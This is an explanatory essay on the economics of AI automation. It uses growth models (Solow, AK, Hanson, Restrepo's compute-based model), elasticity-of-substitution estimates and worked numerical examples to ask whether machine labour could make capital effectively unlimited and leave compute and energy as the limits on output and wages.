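# Could AI automation make productive capital effectively unlimited, leaving compute and energy as the limits on growth?

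## The claim and the growth theory behind it

Productive capital is the stock of machines, buildings, vehicles and software that an economy uses to make goods and services. Firms add to it every year by investing, but new capital is worth little without workers to use it. For example, a haulage company with ten drivers gains almost nothing from an eleventh truck. Artificial intelligence (AI) might remove this limit. If programs and robots could do the work of drivers and everyone else, a company could buy the labour along with the truck. Some economists and AI companies have built a two-part claim about growth on that idea.

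The first concerns labour. Factories can produce machine labour, meaning work that AI systems and robots do in place of people, so a shortage of workers would no longer limit how much capital is worth having. Under full automation, machines can do every task needed for production at no greater cost than people. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models, concludes that full automation would raise the growth rate dramatically, because machines could then make more machines.

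The second part of the claim is that compute and energy would set the pace of growth instead. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute, the computing power available to the economy, measured in operations per second. In its model, growth in compute drives growth in output. Computers run on electricity, so compute in turn depends on the energy supply. Sam Altman, as head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave the industry's version of the whole claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He describes robots running the supply chain that builds more robots, chip factories and data centres, and the cost of intelligence falling close to the cost of electricity.

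The sensible reading of "unlimited" capital is that the limited supply of people would no longer make each new machine earn less than the last, and the supply of chips and power would become the limit instead. Capital would still be scarce if chips, data centres and power stations were scarce, since they are themselves capital. Investment can expand the supply of chips and power, unlike the supply of people, but not necessarily quickly.

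### Four meanings of "unbounded"

Output will grow without limit if an economy keeps growing at even 2 percent a year, which doubles it every 35 years. Rich countries have grown at roughly that rate for over a century. People who predict unlimited output from AI usually mean something stronger, and *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) distinguishes two versions of this stronger claim.

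In what they call a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, though output stays finite on any given date. Their example is an economy in which machines do everything, so output equals the capital stock K times its productivity A. If people invest a share s of output and productivity improves at a rate g, output grows at g + sA, ignoring wear and tear. The growth rate keeps rising because A does.

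In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time, which is a mathematical singularity. This can happen when technology's growth rate rises as technology advances. If the level of technology, A, rises each year by A to the power 1 + φ, with φ above zero, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a recent model with this property, in which a growing stock of data lets machines take over more tasks and a growing stock of capital generates more data. Either process alone produces only finite growth, but together they produce a singularity.

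The table compares the three paths using simple arithmetic. All start with output at 1 and a growth rate of 2 percent, compounded continuously. On the second path, the growth rate itself rises by 2 percent a year; on the third, it rises in proportion to output.

| Years from the start | Steady growth | Growth that speeds up (Type I) | Infinite output in finite time (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
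| 40 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 5.6 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 600 | – |

After 25 years, a statistician would struggle to tell the second path from the third. Nobody expects an economy to follow the third path to its end. Trammell and Korinek (2020) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the longer guide that preceded their review, that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. An economy could follow one of these curves for a while, until it runs into land, energy or some other limit that has not mattered much lately. A singularity in a model is therefore a reason to expect acceleration, but it doesn't show where the acceleration ends.

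The fourth meaning is that the cost of productive capacity approaches zero. Altman's remark about intelligence belongs here, except that the cost of electricity is a floor well above zero. Prices can fall to zero without making growth unlimited. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on work by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, gives the example of software, which makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. If all software became free tomorrow, people would use much more of it and output would rise, but only by a finite amount.

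Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), define "explosive growth" more practically, as a year in which world output exceeds 130 percent of its highest previous level. This means growth of about 30 percent and excludes any rebound from a crash. At that rate, output doubles in under three years. By comparison, an economy needs to grow only 4.7 percent a year to double in fifteen years, and 16.6 percent a year to grow tenfold in that time (Moll and Imas, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026). Even in the "extreme" scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth is 15 percent a year, half the explosive threshold.

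### Production functions

Economists analyse growth with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs can produce. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves that a given number of ovens and bakers can make. For a whole economy, the simplest version has two inputs, capital (K) and labour (L).

Most models assume constant returns to scale, which means that multiplying every input by some number multiplies output by the same number. A second bakery with the same ovens, staff and premises should bake as much bread as the first. Trammell and Korinek write that doubling the earth, with all its labour and capital, would presumably double output.

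Diminishing returns are compatible with this, because they occur when one input increases while the others stay fixed. A baker with one oven gains a lot from a second, less from a third, and almost nothing from a tenth, because no one is free to load it.

Effective capital is the capital stock multiplied by its productivity, so an oven that bakes twice as fast counts as two. But if one baker can keep up with only three ordinary ovens, neither buying more ovens nor improving them will raise output past what those three can produce.

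A standard formula makes the point exact. Economists call it the Cobb-Douglas function, and with commonly used numbers it reads

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output. Start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1. Doubling capital alone raises output to the cube root of 2, or 1.26, a gain of 26 percent. Doubling labour as well brings output to exactly 2, as constant returns require. To double output with capital alone, the economy would need eight times as much of it, and each unit would then produce on average a quarter of what the first one did.

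In a competitive market, each input earns what its last unit adds to output, so the exponent of 1/3 is also the capital share, the fraction of all income that goes to the owners of capital. Of every $100 the bakery earns after paying for flour, about $33 goes to whoever owns the ovens and $67 to the people who bake. Estimates for real economies vary with what counts as capital income. Trammell and Korinek give about a third for the developed world, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives around a quarter. The scenarios by Korinek and colleagues start from a labour share of 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for all other income.

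Economists can use the capital share to work out how much of past growth came from investment. If output and capital per worker both grow by 2 percent a year, as they roughly have since the Industrial Revolution, capital with a one-third share accounts for a third of the growth in output per worker, or about 0.7 points. The other 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that increases in capital and labour don't explain. In the bakery, it is the extra bread that comes from a better recipe or a smarter rota, with the same ovens and the same hours. This part is twice as large as investment's contribution, or three times as large if capital's share is a quarter.

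The argument about AI also depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If ovens become 1 percent cheaper relative to bakers, and bakeries respond by raising the number of ovens per baker by half a percent, the elasticity is one half. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people need one of each whatever the prices. Two brands of the same flour have a very high elasticity. When the elasticity is below one, production needs both inputs, but when it is above one, growth in either input alone can sustain growth in output. The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of exactly one, on the border between these two cases.

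The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters much more once capital becomes abundant. In an economy where capital starts with a one-third share of income and labour is fixed, doubling capital raises output by 20 percent if the elasticity is one half, 26 percent if it is one, and 30 percent if it is two. Those figures are so close that a few decades of data might not show which elasticity is right. If capital instead increases a millionfold, output grows more than a hundred-thousandfold with an elasticity of two and a hundredfold with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of one half, output rises by only about half, and more capital would add almost nothing.

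Trammell and Korinek judge that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour today is no higher than one, and their earlier guide cites estimates well below one. At those values, no quantity of machines can make up for a lack of people. The elasticity of substitution also applies between tasks. When it is low, an essential task can be a weak link, meaning that its low output limits the output of the whole.

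### Why the Solow model stops growing

Robert Solow's 1950s growth model adds saving to the production function. People save a fixed share of output each year and turn it into new capital, while a fixed share of the existing capital wears out. The capital stock grows as long as people add more capital than wears out.

Suppose an economy saves 20 percent of its output each year, loses 5 percent of its capital to wear, and keeps labour fixed at 1. With one unit of capital, output is 1. The economy saves 0.20 and loses 0.05, so capital grows by 15 percent that year and output grows by about 5 percent. Poor countries have sometimes grown this fast by investing heavily. But wear rises in proportion to capital, while output rises more slowly. When capital reaches 8 units, output has only doubled to 2. Saving and wear are then both 0.40, so all investment goes into replacing worn-out capital and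 growth stops. Economists call this point the steady state.

Saving more raises the steady state but does not eliminate it. If people double their saving rate to 40 percent, capital climbs to about 22.6 units and output to 2.8, where growth stops again. Doubling the number of workers would eventually double capital and output, but would not raise output per person. Trammell and Korinek observe that even without depreciation, the growth rate in a Cobb-Douglas economy would fall towards zero, although capital and output could keep rising forever.

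Only better technology keeps income per person rising. If each worker becomes 2 percent more productive every year, which economists call labour-augmenting technology, the economy behaves as if its workforce were growing by 2 percent. This growth in the effective workforce keeps investment worthwhile, and output per person grows by 2 percent a year with the capital share unchanged. Total factor productivity growth of 1.3 percent is enough to produce this 2 percent income growth, because richer people save more and so build more capital. Aghion and colleagues give the general rule that growth in income per person equals total factor productivity growth divided by one minus the capital share.

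All of this assumes that investment cannot change the amount of labour, L. Moll and Imas, who doubt that double-digit growth is coming soon, agree that in theory, when machines replace labour, diminishing returns weaken or vanish and growth driven by capital alone becomes possible.

### The record of 2 percent growth

Actual growth in the leading economies has been steady. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds that US growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, enough to make the average person about twenty times richer. Growth never left that trend for long, even as the country adopted electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet, several of which automated work on a huge scale. In the most striking case, computing, a desktop machine now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the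 1970s.

Economists who expect modest effects from AI use this as their main evidence. If electricity and the computer did not raise the growth trend, they see little reason why the next general-purpose technology should. Jones also raises the more pessimistic possibility that the great inventions kept growth from slowing down, in which case AI might only sustain 2 percent growth for a few more decades.

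People who expect growth to accelerate read the same line differently. The Solow model predicts steady growth at the pace of labour-augmenting technology when workers are essential, and they remained essential in every decade of the record. These people also look further back. The scientific background to the 2025 economics prize (Nobel Prize, 2025) describes most of human history as long stagnation broken by short bursts of growth, with sustained growth beginning only with the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Korinek infer that if growth has accelerated once, another acceleration can't be ruled out.

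The long trend is good evidence about technologies that automate some tasks and leave the rest to people, but weak evidence about full automation, which no country has tried. A single past acceleration is also weak evidence for a second one. Erdil and Besiroglu, who take the case for explosive growth seriously, concede that it applies growth models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

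With so little direct evidence, forecasts depend heavily on people's prior beliefs. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the chance of world growth above 15 percent in any single year before 2100. The median estimate was 25 percent among the experts and 5 percent among the superforecasters. After the two groups read and debated each other's reasons, the experts' median was unchanged and the superforecasters' fell to 2.5 percent.

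## Why machine labour could end diminishing returns to capital

Growth stops in the Solow model because an economy can buy more capital but not more labour. A robot that could do a baker's whole job would remove that limit. A bakery with more ovens than bakers could buy a robot with each new oven, and the hundredth oven and robot would bake as much bread as the first pair.

In the Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier, one worker with one unit of tools produces one unit of output a year. If a robot that can replace the worker costs two units of capital, then three units buy a robot and its tools, which also produce one unit of output a year. Six units buy two robots with tools and double the output. Adding only tools still brings diminishing returns, but adding robots and tools together does not, because the robots supply the extra labour.

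### The AK model

Output in this economy is a fixed multiple of the capital stock, Y = A × K, where A is the output that a unit of capital yields in a year. In the example, A is one third. Economists call this the AK model. If people save a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, the stock grows by sAK − dK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = s × A − d

When machines supply the labour, output is proportional to capital, so both grow at the same rate. In the Solow model, output per unit of capital (A) falls as capital accumulates, but here it stays constant and growth continues. A higher saving rate then raises growth permanently.

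Even without diminishing returns, growth can be slow. If A is one third, the capital stock is worth three years of output. If people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, saving adds 6.7 percent to the stock and the economy grows by 1.7 percent a year, about as fast as rich countries already grow. If A were 2, capital would be worth only half a year of output, saving would add 40 percent to the stock, and the economy would grow by 35 percent a year.

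So the result depends on how much output a unit of automated capital yields. In this example, moving from the slow case to the fast one would require robots to become about fifteen times cheaper, or all capital to become six times as productive. Using data on what industries buy from each other, the research group Forethought estimates that an economy with free labour could double roughly every year.

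### Hanson's model of machine intelligence

Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built an early model of the switch from human to machine labour, with assumptions he meant to be cautious. In his model, doubling all inputs less than doubles output, and general technology improves by 1 percent a year. Computer prices halve every two years, so eventually a computer that can do a person's job costs less than the person. Growth then jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

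The jump has two causes. The first is that computers gain weight in production. When their weight is only 2 percent, their falling price adds 0.7 percentage points to growth. Once they also take over labour's weight of 25 percent, the same fall in price adds 9.4 points. The second cause is that investment magnifies this gain more than before. Extra output buys more capital, which produces more output, and this multiplier roughly doubles, from 2.1 to 4.3, because output can now buy labour too.

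The acceleration depends entirely on computers getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant, Hanson's formula would give growth of about 4.3 percent even with machines doing all the work. His assumption about prices has held up well. Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, find that the quality-adjusted price of AI hardware fell by 97 percent between 2013 and 2024. This is a fall of about 27 percent a year, which halves the price every 2.2 years.

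Other assumptions make the result look stronger than it should. Hanson assumes that the price of a machine worker falls as fast as the price of a computer, although much human work needs arms and legs, to which Moore's law doesn't apply. He also ignores wear and assumes that new capital is ready as soon as someone pays for it.

If some jobs stay human, for example because customers like being served by a person, and people keep a fifth of labour's original weight, the doubling time rises only from 18 months to 27. The effect is this mild because the Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, the remaining human jobs would slow growth much more.

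Hanson also works out a version in which computers take over one job after another. Every job makes the others more valuable, so a computer that takes over one job raises the value of human work in all the rest. Within a job, though, the computer replaces the person. Wages therefore rise for a long time while machines do few of the jobs, and can fall once machines do most of them. A long history of machines raising wages is thus consistent with a later fall. Machines could go from a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years if output per person were growing by 22 percent a year and people's advantage over computers were three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile of difficulty to automate as in one at the 25th.

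### How replaceable workers have to be

Trammell and Korinek start from the simplest case, in which machines and people can each do everything. Output is then the sum of what machines make and what people make:

Y = A × K + B × L

Here B is the output of one worker, and A is the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Wages do not fall in this economy, but they become a tiny share of output. If people initially produce 60 percent of output and machine output grows by 35 percent a year, the human share falls to 7 percent after ten years.

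Machines might not have to replace people everywhere to end diminishing returns to capital. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy where robots can build robots and factories without human labour, but making consumer goods still requires people. If the consumer sector follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, with an exponent of one third on capital, consumption grows a third as fast as the capital stock, and labour's share of income from consumer goods stays at two thirds. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in that sector is below one, consumption is limited by the number of workers and their productivity, however many robots there are.

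Firms will eventually find even expensive robots worth buying, because wages rise as workers get more and better tools. In the example at the start of this section, that happens once an average worker's tools are worth half the price of a robot. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines able to do all work are possible at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. They therefore expect rapid growth at some point, even if not soon.

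But a robot can be profitable without being cheap enough to sustain growth. The Solow economy with 20 percent saving and 5 percent wear stopped growing at 8 units of capital per worker. At that point, any robot costing less than 16 units is worth buying, but capital could keep growing without better technology only if robots cost no more than about 3 units. If they cost between about 3 and 16 units, firms would buy them and output would rise, then level off again at a higher level.

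Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, makes the same point more generally. Endless growth requires saving to exceed depreciation however much capital there is. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, output per unit of capital cannot fall below a certain minimum, but that minimum can be too low to sustain growth. Suppose the elasticity is two, and capital initially earns a third of income and is worth three years of output. The minimum is then a ninth of the initial output per unit of capital, at which point capital would be worth 27 years of output. Saving 20 percent of output would add only 0.7 percent to that stock each year, far less than the 5 percent lost to wear, so growth would stop long before capital reached that level. Easier substitution could therefore greatly increase capital owners' share of income and still leave the economy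 in a steady state.

Albrecht also worries that fast progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. A common rule of thumb was that capital loses 5 to 10 percent of its value a year, but the graphics chips that run AI lose closer to 30 percent. The table applies the growth formula to both ends of that range, with saving at 20 percent of output.

| Capital needed to produce a year's output, measured in output | Growth if 5 percent is lost each year | Growth if 30 percent is lost each year |
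|---|---|---|
| 4 years' worth | none | the stock shrinks |
| 3 years' worth | 1.7% | the stock shrinks |
| 1 year's worth | 15% | the stock shrinks |
| 6 months' worth | 35% | 10% |
| 3 months' worth | 75% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, even capital that produces its own value in a year cannot sustain itself at this saving rate. But that column overstates the problem for chips. Albrecht attributes most of the 30 percent to obsolescence and perhaps 5 percent to physical decay. An obsolete chip still performs as many operations as it did when new, but its price has dropped because newer chips do more for the money. The stock of effective capital therefore shrinks much more slowly than its resale value, and each year's saving buys better chips. Obsolescence matters mainly to investors, who won't buy a machine unless it earns enough to cover the fall in its price plus the 3 to 5 percent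 they want for waiting.

### Capital and labour as complements so far

Economists call two inputs complements if the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and substitutes if it is above one. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that capital and labour have been complements throughout modern history and that AI will turn them into substitutes. Their essay is a response to the French economist Thomas Piketty, who held that the two were already substitutes, so the rich could keep accumulating wealth without the return on capital falling much.

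Several kinds of evidence suggest that, contrary to Piketty, capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. Capital's share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent while the capital stock has grown enormously. That would be a coincidence if capital could easily replace labour, but if production needs both, spending on them should rise together, as it does for left and right shoes. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker also tend to have smaller capital shares. Finally, inventors have mostly tried to save labour. In an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand equally good robots, making the robots 1 percent better would add ten times as much output as making the workers 1 percent better, so the focus on labour suggests that it was the bottleneck.

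Two reviews of direct estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one, but they differ on how far below. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017. They put the long-run elasticity for the whole US economy between 0.45 and 0.87 and reject the Cobb-Douglas value of one. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. They attribute the high average to researchers' choice of methods and to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some results and not others. After correcting for both, they get an average of 0.3.

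With a fixed workforce, no new technology and an initial capital share of one third, unlimited capital would raise output by 19 percent if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.3, and by 39 percent if it is 0.45. If the elasticity is 0.87, output would rise fifteenfold but no further.

In the newest estimate, Luduvice and Pinheiro treat AI as a separate kind of capital. They find an elasticity of about 0.89 between AI and a combination of skilled workers and equipment, which makes them weak complements. They estimate that the stock of AI capital, adjusted for quality, grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, but AI's weight in production was still about 2.4 percent. These results are useful evidence about how firms used AI when it was a small addition to human work, but they provide little evidence about AI that does the whole job.

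All the historical estimates share this limitation, because the machines behind them all needed people. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that, in a sense, nothing has yet been fully automated. Even a chip factory that looks nearly empty depends on people to design and build its machines and to mine the materials for them. Across the whole supply chain, about half of each dollar spent on American computers and electronics still goes to workers, and that share has been very stable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses this measure to look for production that no longer needs people at any stage.

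Aghion and colleagues describe an early model by the economist Joseph Zeira in which automation steadily raises capital's share of income, and growth rises with it. If total factor productivity grows by 1.3 percent a year, raising that share from a third to a half would lift growth in income per person from 2 percent to 2.6 percent. Automation has gone on since at least the Industrial Revolution, but neither growth nor the capital share has followed that pattern.

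Trammell and Korinek give a better account, in which tasks are complements. When machines take over half of the tasks that people still do, workers move to the other half, and each of those tasks gets twice as much labour. As long as machines are plentiful, this has the same effect as making workers more productive. If the economy automates a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth is steady, much as it has been in the past. This pattern ends only when no human tasks remain, or when automation runs so far ahead of investment that there are too few machines for the tasks they could do. From then on, adding a machine raises output as much as adding a worker does.

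I find nothing in the historical estimates that contradicts this switch, and nothing that shows it will happen.

In their essay, Trammell and Patel argue that automating all work would be so valuable that someone will eventually do it. Their argument holds even if some human jobs remain, as long as each product has a machine-made alternative that buyers consider a fairly close substitute. Spending then wouldn't shift to the human-made version as the machine-made one becomes plentiful.

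### Hammond's objection to the AK model

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond criticises forecasts such as Erdil and Besiroglu's and argues that economists should treat the AK model as a toy model. The model gives endless growth only if output is exactly proportional to capital. If output rises with capital to the power 0.95 instead of 1, diminishing returns come back and growth eventually stops.

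That is correct, but "eventually" can be a very long time. If the economy that grows by 35 percent a year had an exponent of 0.95, its capital stock would still be growing by 23 percent a year after expanding a thousandfold. Growth would stop only when the stock was about a billion billion times its original size, and land or energy would run short well before that. The exact exponent determines whether growth can last forever, but it matters much less for the first few decades.

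Hammond also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each additional worker worth very little. There, labour grew faster than everything else, whereas in the AK argument tools and labour grow together. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants with the same skills as the locals. In their model, wages return to their old level once investors have built enough capital for the larger population.

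His point about demand is harder to dismiss. A pizzeria might reinvest its profits and make pizza ever more cheaply, but people would eventually have enough pizza. If owners put all their income into more factories, production would exceed what people wanted to buy. Trammell answers, in the interview with Patel, that new products have kept demand growing. A Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected people to tire of horses, yogurt and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. It is an open question whether new products will appear fast enough to absorb growth of 30 percent a year.

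Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before it settles again. He doubts that growth will reach 30 percent a year for any length of time.

### Full automation or a long series of bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Tamay Besiroglu gives a 65 percent chance that growth will reach at least ten times its past rate for a decade or more once AI can do most human work. The economist Matt Clancy gives 10 to 20 percent. Both accept that such growth probably requires machines either to take over all tasks or to take over the remaining ones much faster than before, but they disagree about whether that will happen.

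Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks", from licensing rules to jobs that a machine can learn only as slowly as an apprentice does. He notes that automation has already spread through docks, assembly lines and calculation without accelerating growth, even though companies have always had good reason to automate whatever was still expensive. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and needed costly changes around them, while a sufficiently general AI could take over many tasks at once. The computing power behind it also grows with investment, unlike the supply of engineers.

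Besiroglu thinks that output could rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. The task model by Trammell and Korinek gives a similar figure under favourable conditions. With unlimited machine labour on three quarters of tasks and an elasticity of one half between tasks, output is sixteen times what people could produce alone. With an elasticity close to zero, it is only four times as much, and the whole gain comes from people moving to the remaining quarter of tasks.

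The economy's growth rate then depends on how long the change takes. A sixteenfold rise means growth of about 15 percent a year if it takes twenty years, and 2.8 percent if it takes a century.

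## How computing power could come to set output and wages

In the AK model, capital is a single substance that can become an oven, a robot or a factory. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, replaces that capital with compute. His model has only two inputs, people and compute, so it is easy to see what would happen to output and wages if compute became the limit on growth.

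### The two premises

Restrepo describes production as a long list of tasks. People or machines can do the work, and for machines each unit of it takes a certain amount of compute. The work done on a task is the sum of the two:

work done = human work + (compute used ÷ compute needed per unit of work)

For many tasks, the compute needed is infinite today because nobody knows how to write a program that does them. Restrepo's first premise is that the compute needed for every task eventually falls to a finite amount and stays there. He accordingly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a known method for turning compute into any kind of work, though using that method may still cost more than hiring someone.

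Some work seems to need a person, however capable the program is. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, for example with a system that performs like the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a commentary on his paper, doubt that this works for sport, where spectators pay to watch people struggle. But they don't think the exception matters much for growth, because compute only needs to be able to do some set of tasks that could keep output growing without the others.

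The second premise is that total compute grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second (a 1 followed by 21 zeros), that a human brain performs between 10^15 and 10^18, and that compute might eventually reach 10^54. He concludes that machines are on course to exceed human brainpower by orders of magnitude. By the same figures, though, all the computers he counts today match between a thousand and a million brains, far fewer than the world's 8 billion.

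Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's stock of AI chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million brain-sized programs, using the low estimate of the brain's computing power, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. At that pace, the chips would match 8 billion brains in about eight years, or about sixteen using the high estimate.

Growth "without limit" is physically impossible, but Restrepo's results only require compute to become large enough. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a simulation model of AI and the economy, caps compute at about 6 × 10^30 operations per second. This assumes that 1 percent of the solar energy Earth receives powers chips of the present kind at their maximum theoretical efficiency. The cap is a tiny fraction of 10^54, but 800 to 800,000 times the combined computing power of all living people's brains.

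### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows forever. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, logistics, science and national security. He calls work supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work and the value of one more unit of it both stay bounded. He suggests this category includes crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and possibly that of academic economists.

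Restrepo counts work as supplementary only if its price stops rising, so a task can be a bottleneck even when output can grow indefinitely without more of it. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is two, for example, the value of another unit of a task whose quantity is fixed rises with the square root of output. An economy that became a hundred times richer would pay ten times as much for it.

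His first proposition is that machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. Output grows without limit as compute does, because spreading compute evenly over all the tasks would be enough to make output proportional to compute. If a bottleneck task is left entirely to people, the amount of work done on it can't grow, so the value of that work must rise as output grows. A unit of compute used elsewhere becomes no more valuable than before. Eventually, moving some compute to the human task adds more value than using it elsewhere, however much compute each unit of work takes.

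This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, by which two trading countries both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best. But if people did some tasks and machines did only the rest, the economy would have ever more of the machines' work and a fixed amount of the people's. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, it is efficient for the large one to produce both goods and the small one to specialise.

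According to Fortune (2026), the paper argues that most human work won't be automated. Restrepo writes only that much of today's work "may not be essential for future growth" and might therefore stay with people. If every task is a bottleneck, machines end up doing some of the work in every task.

### A two-task example

Suppose output is the square root of the product of the amounts of work done on two tasks, so both tasks are essential. The economy has 100 workers, each of whom can do one unit of work on either task. Without compute, output is highest, at 50, with 50 workers on each task.

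Now suppose the economy gains 10,000 units of compute that can do only the first task, at one unit of compute per unit of work. All the workers move to the second task. The economy then does 10,000 units of the first task and 100 of the second, so output is the square root of 10,000 × 100, or 1,000.

If a new program lets compute do the second task too, at the same rate as the first, a worker and a unit of compute become interchangeable. The economy has 10,100 workers and units of compute combined and splits them equally between the two tasks, so it does 5,050 units of each task and output is 5,050.

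The table also shows what people earn, assuming that workers and owners of compute are paid, for each unit of labor or compute, what the last unit adds to output. Rent is the price of using a unit of compute for a year.

| State of the economy | Output | Wage per worker | Rent per unit of compute | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compute | 50 | 0.5 | – | 100% |
| 10,000 units, one task open to compute | 1,000 | 5 | 0.05 | 50% |
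| 10,000 units, both tasks open | 5,050 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 units, both tasks open | 500,050 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01% |

While people are the only ones who can do the second task, doubling compute raises output by just 41 percent. Once compute can do both, doubling it almost doubles output. Restrepo's second proposition is that any economy that meets his premises ends up this way, whatever its original production function, as long as it has constant returns to scale. If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

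Y = A × (Q + H)

Here Q is the stock of compute, A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and H is the compute-equivalent of all human skill. In the example, A is one half and H is 100. H is the sum of the compute needed to replace each person in whichever task they can do that would take the most compute. If replacing a nurse takes 10 units for keeping records and 1,000 for bedside care, the nurse counts as 1,000 and should do bedside care, because that frees the most compute for other uses. When some supplementary work stays with people, its contribution is added separately and has an upper limit.

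The third proposition follows directly. As Q grows and H stays the same, output ends up growing at the same rate as compute, even if no other technology improves.

### Why compute caps wages

Once machines can do a job, no employer will pay a worker more than the rent on the compute that would replace them. In the example, one unit of compute replaces a worker and rents for 0.5, so nobody earns more than 0.5. In general, the wage settles at A times the worker's compute-equivalent (Restrepo's fourth proposition).

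Wages stay above zero because compute has other uses. To replace a worker, an employer has to take a unit of compute away from work where it was producing 0.5 a year. Cheaper chips alone don't change this, because a unit of compute still produces 0.5 a year at a lower price.

Better programs don't necessarily lower wages either. If both tasks in the example came to need half as much compute, output would nearly double and the wage would stay at 0.5. The wage depends on how much compute people's best task needs relative to the other task. If the second task needed four units of compute and the first still needed one, the wage would be 1. An advance that cut the second task's requirement to one unit would lower the wage to 0.5.

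People in supplementary work earn less than the cap. Suppose it takes 20 units of compute to replace a musician, and each unit rents for 0.5, so the machine would cost 10. A musician who earns 8 is cheaper and keeps the job, but if the musician's pay rose above 10, the machine would replace them. Such work can provide a living indefinitely, but it doesn't give workers a growing income.

The fifth proposition is that labour's share of income falls towards zero, because total wages can't exceed A times H, however large the economy gets. If a worker's compute-equivalent is the computing capacity of a human brain, labour's share is at most half when machines have as much computing capacity as all human brains combined. If compute then doubled every ten months, that maximum would fall to 1 percent in five and a half years.

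Restrepo adds that workers as a group can't earn less than they would in an economy without AGI. Otherwise, some of them could move to a zone without AGI, produce as before and earn their old wages. In the example, the wage is 0.5 with or without AGI.

Thompson and colleagues object that moving from today's partly automated economy to full automation might well leave people worse off. The example supports this objection, since wages fall from 5 when compute can do only one task to 0.5 once it can do both. A zone that banned the new program wouldn't restore the higher wage, because its workers would still need compute for the first task, and compute now rents for ten times as much. The workers would come out ahead only if they owned enough compute themselves.

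Whether wages drop like this depends on whether automation is limited by compute or by missing programs. Suppose the second task needs 100 units of compute per unit of work, and the program for it has existed all along. The wage rises as compute accumulates, reaching 5 when there are 10,000 units. Machines then become worth using for the second task, and the wage stays at 5. If compute is already plentiful and only the program is missing, the wage can fall from 5 to 0.5 as soon as someone writes it. Restrepo expects the real transition to combine both cases.

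In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy that becomes fully automated over twenty years. Wages rise a little at first, then collapse before the last tasks are automated. When full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three years.

### What the model leaves out

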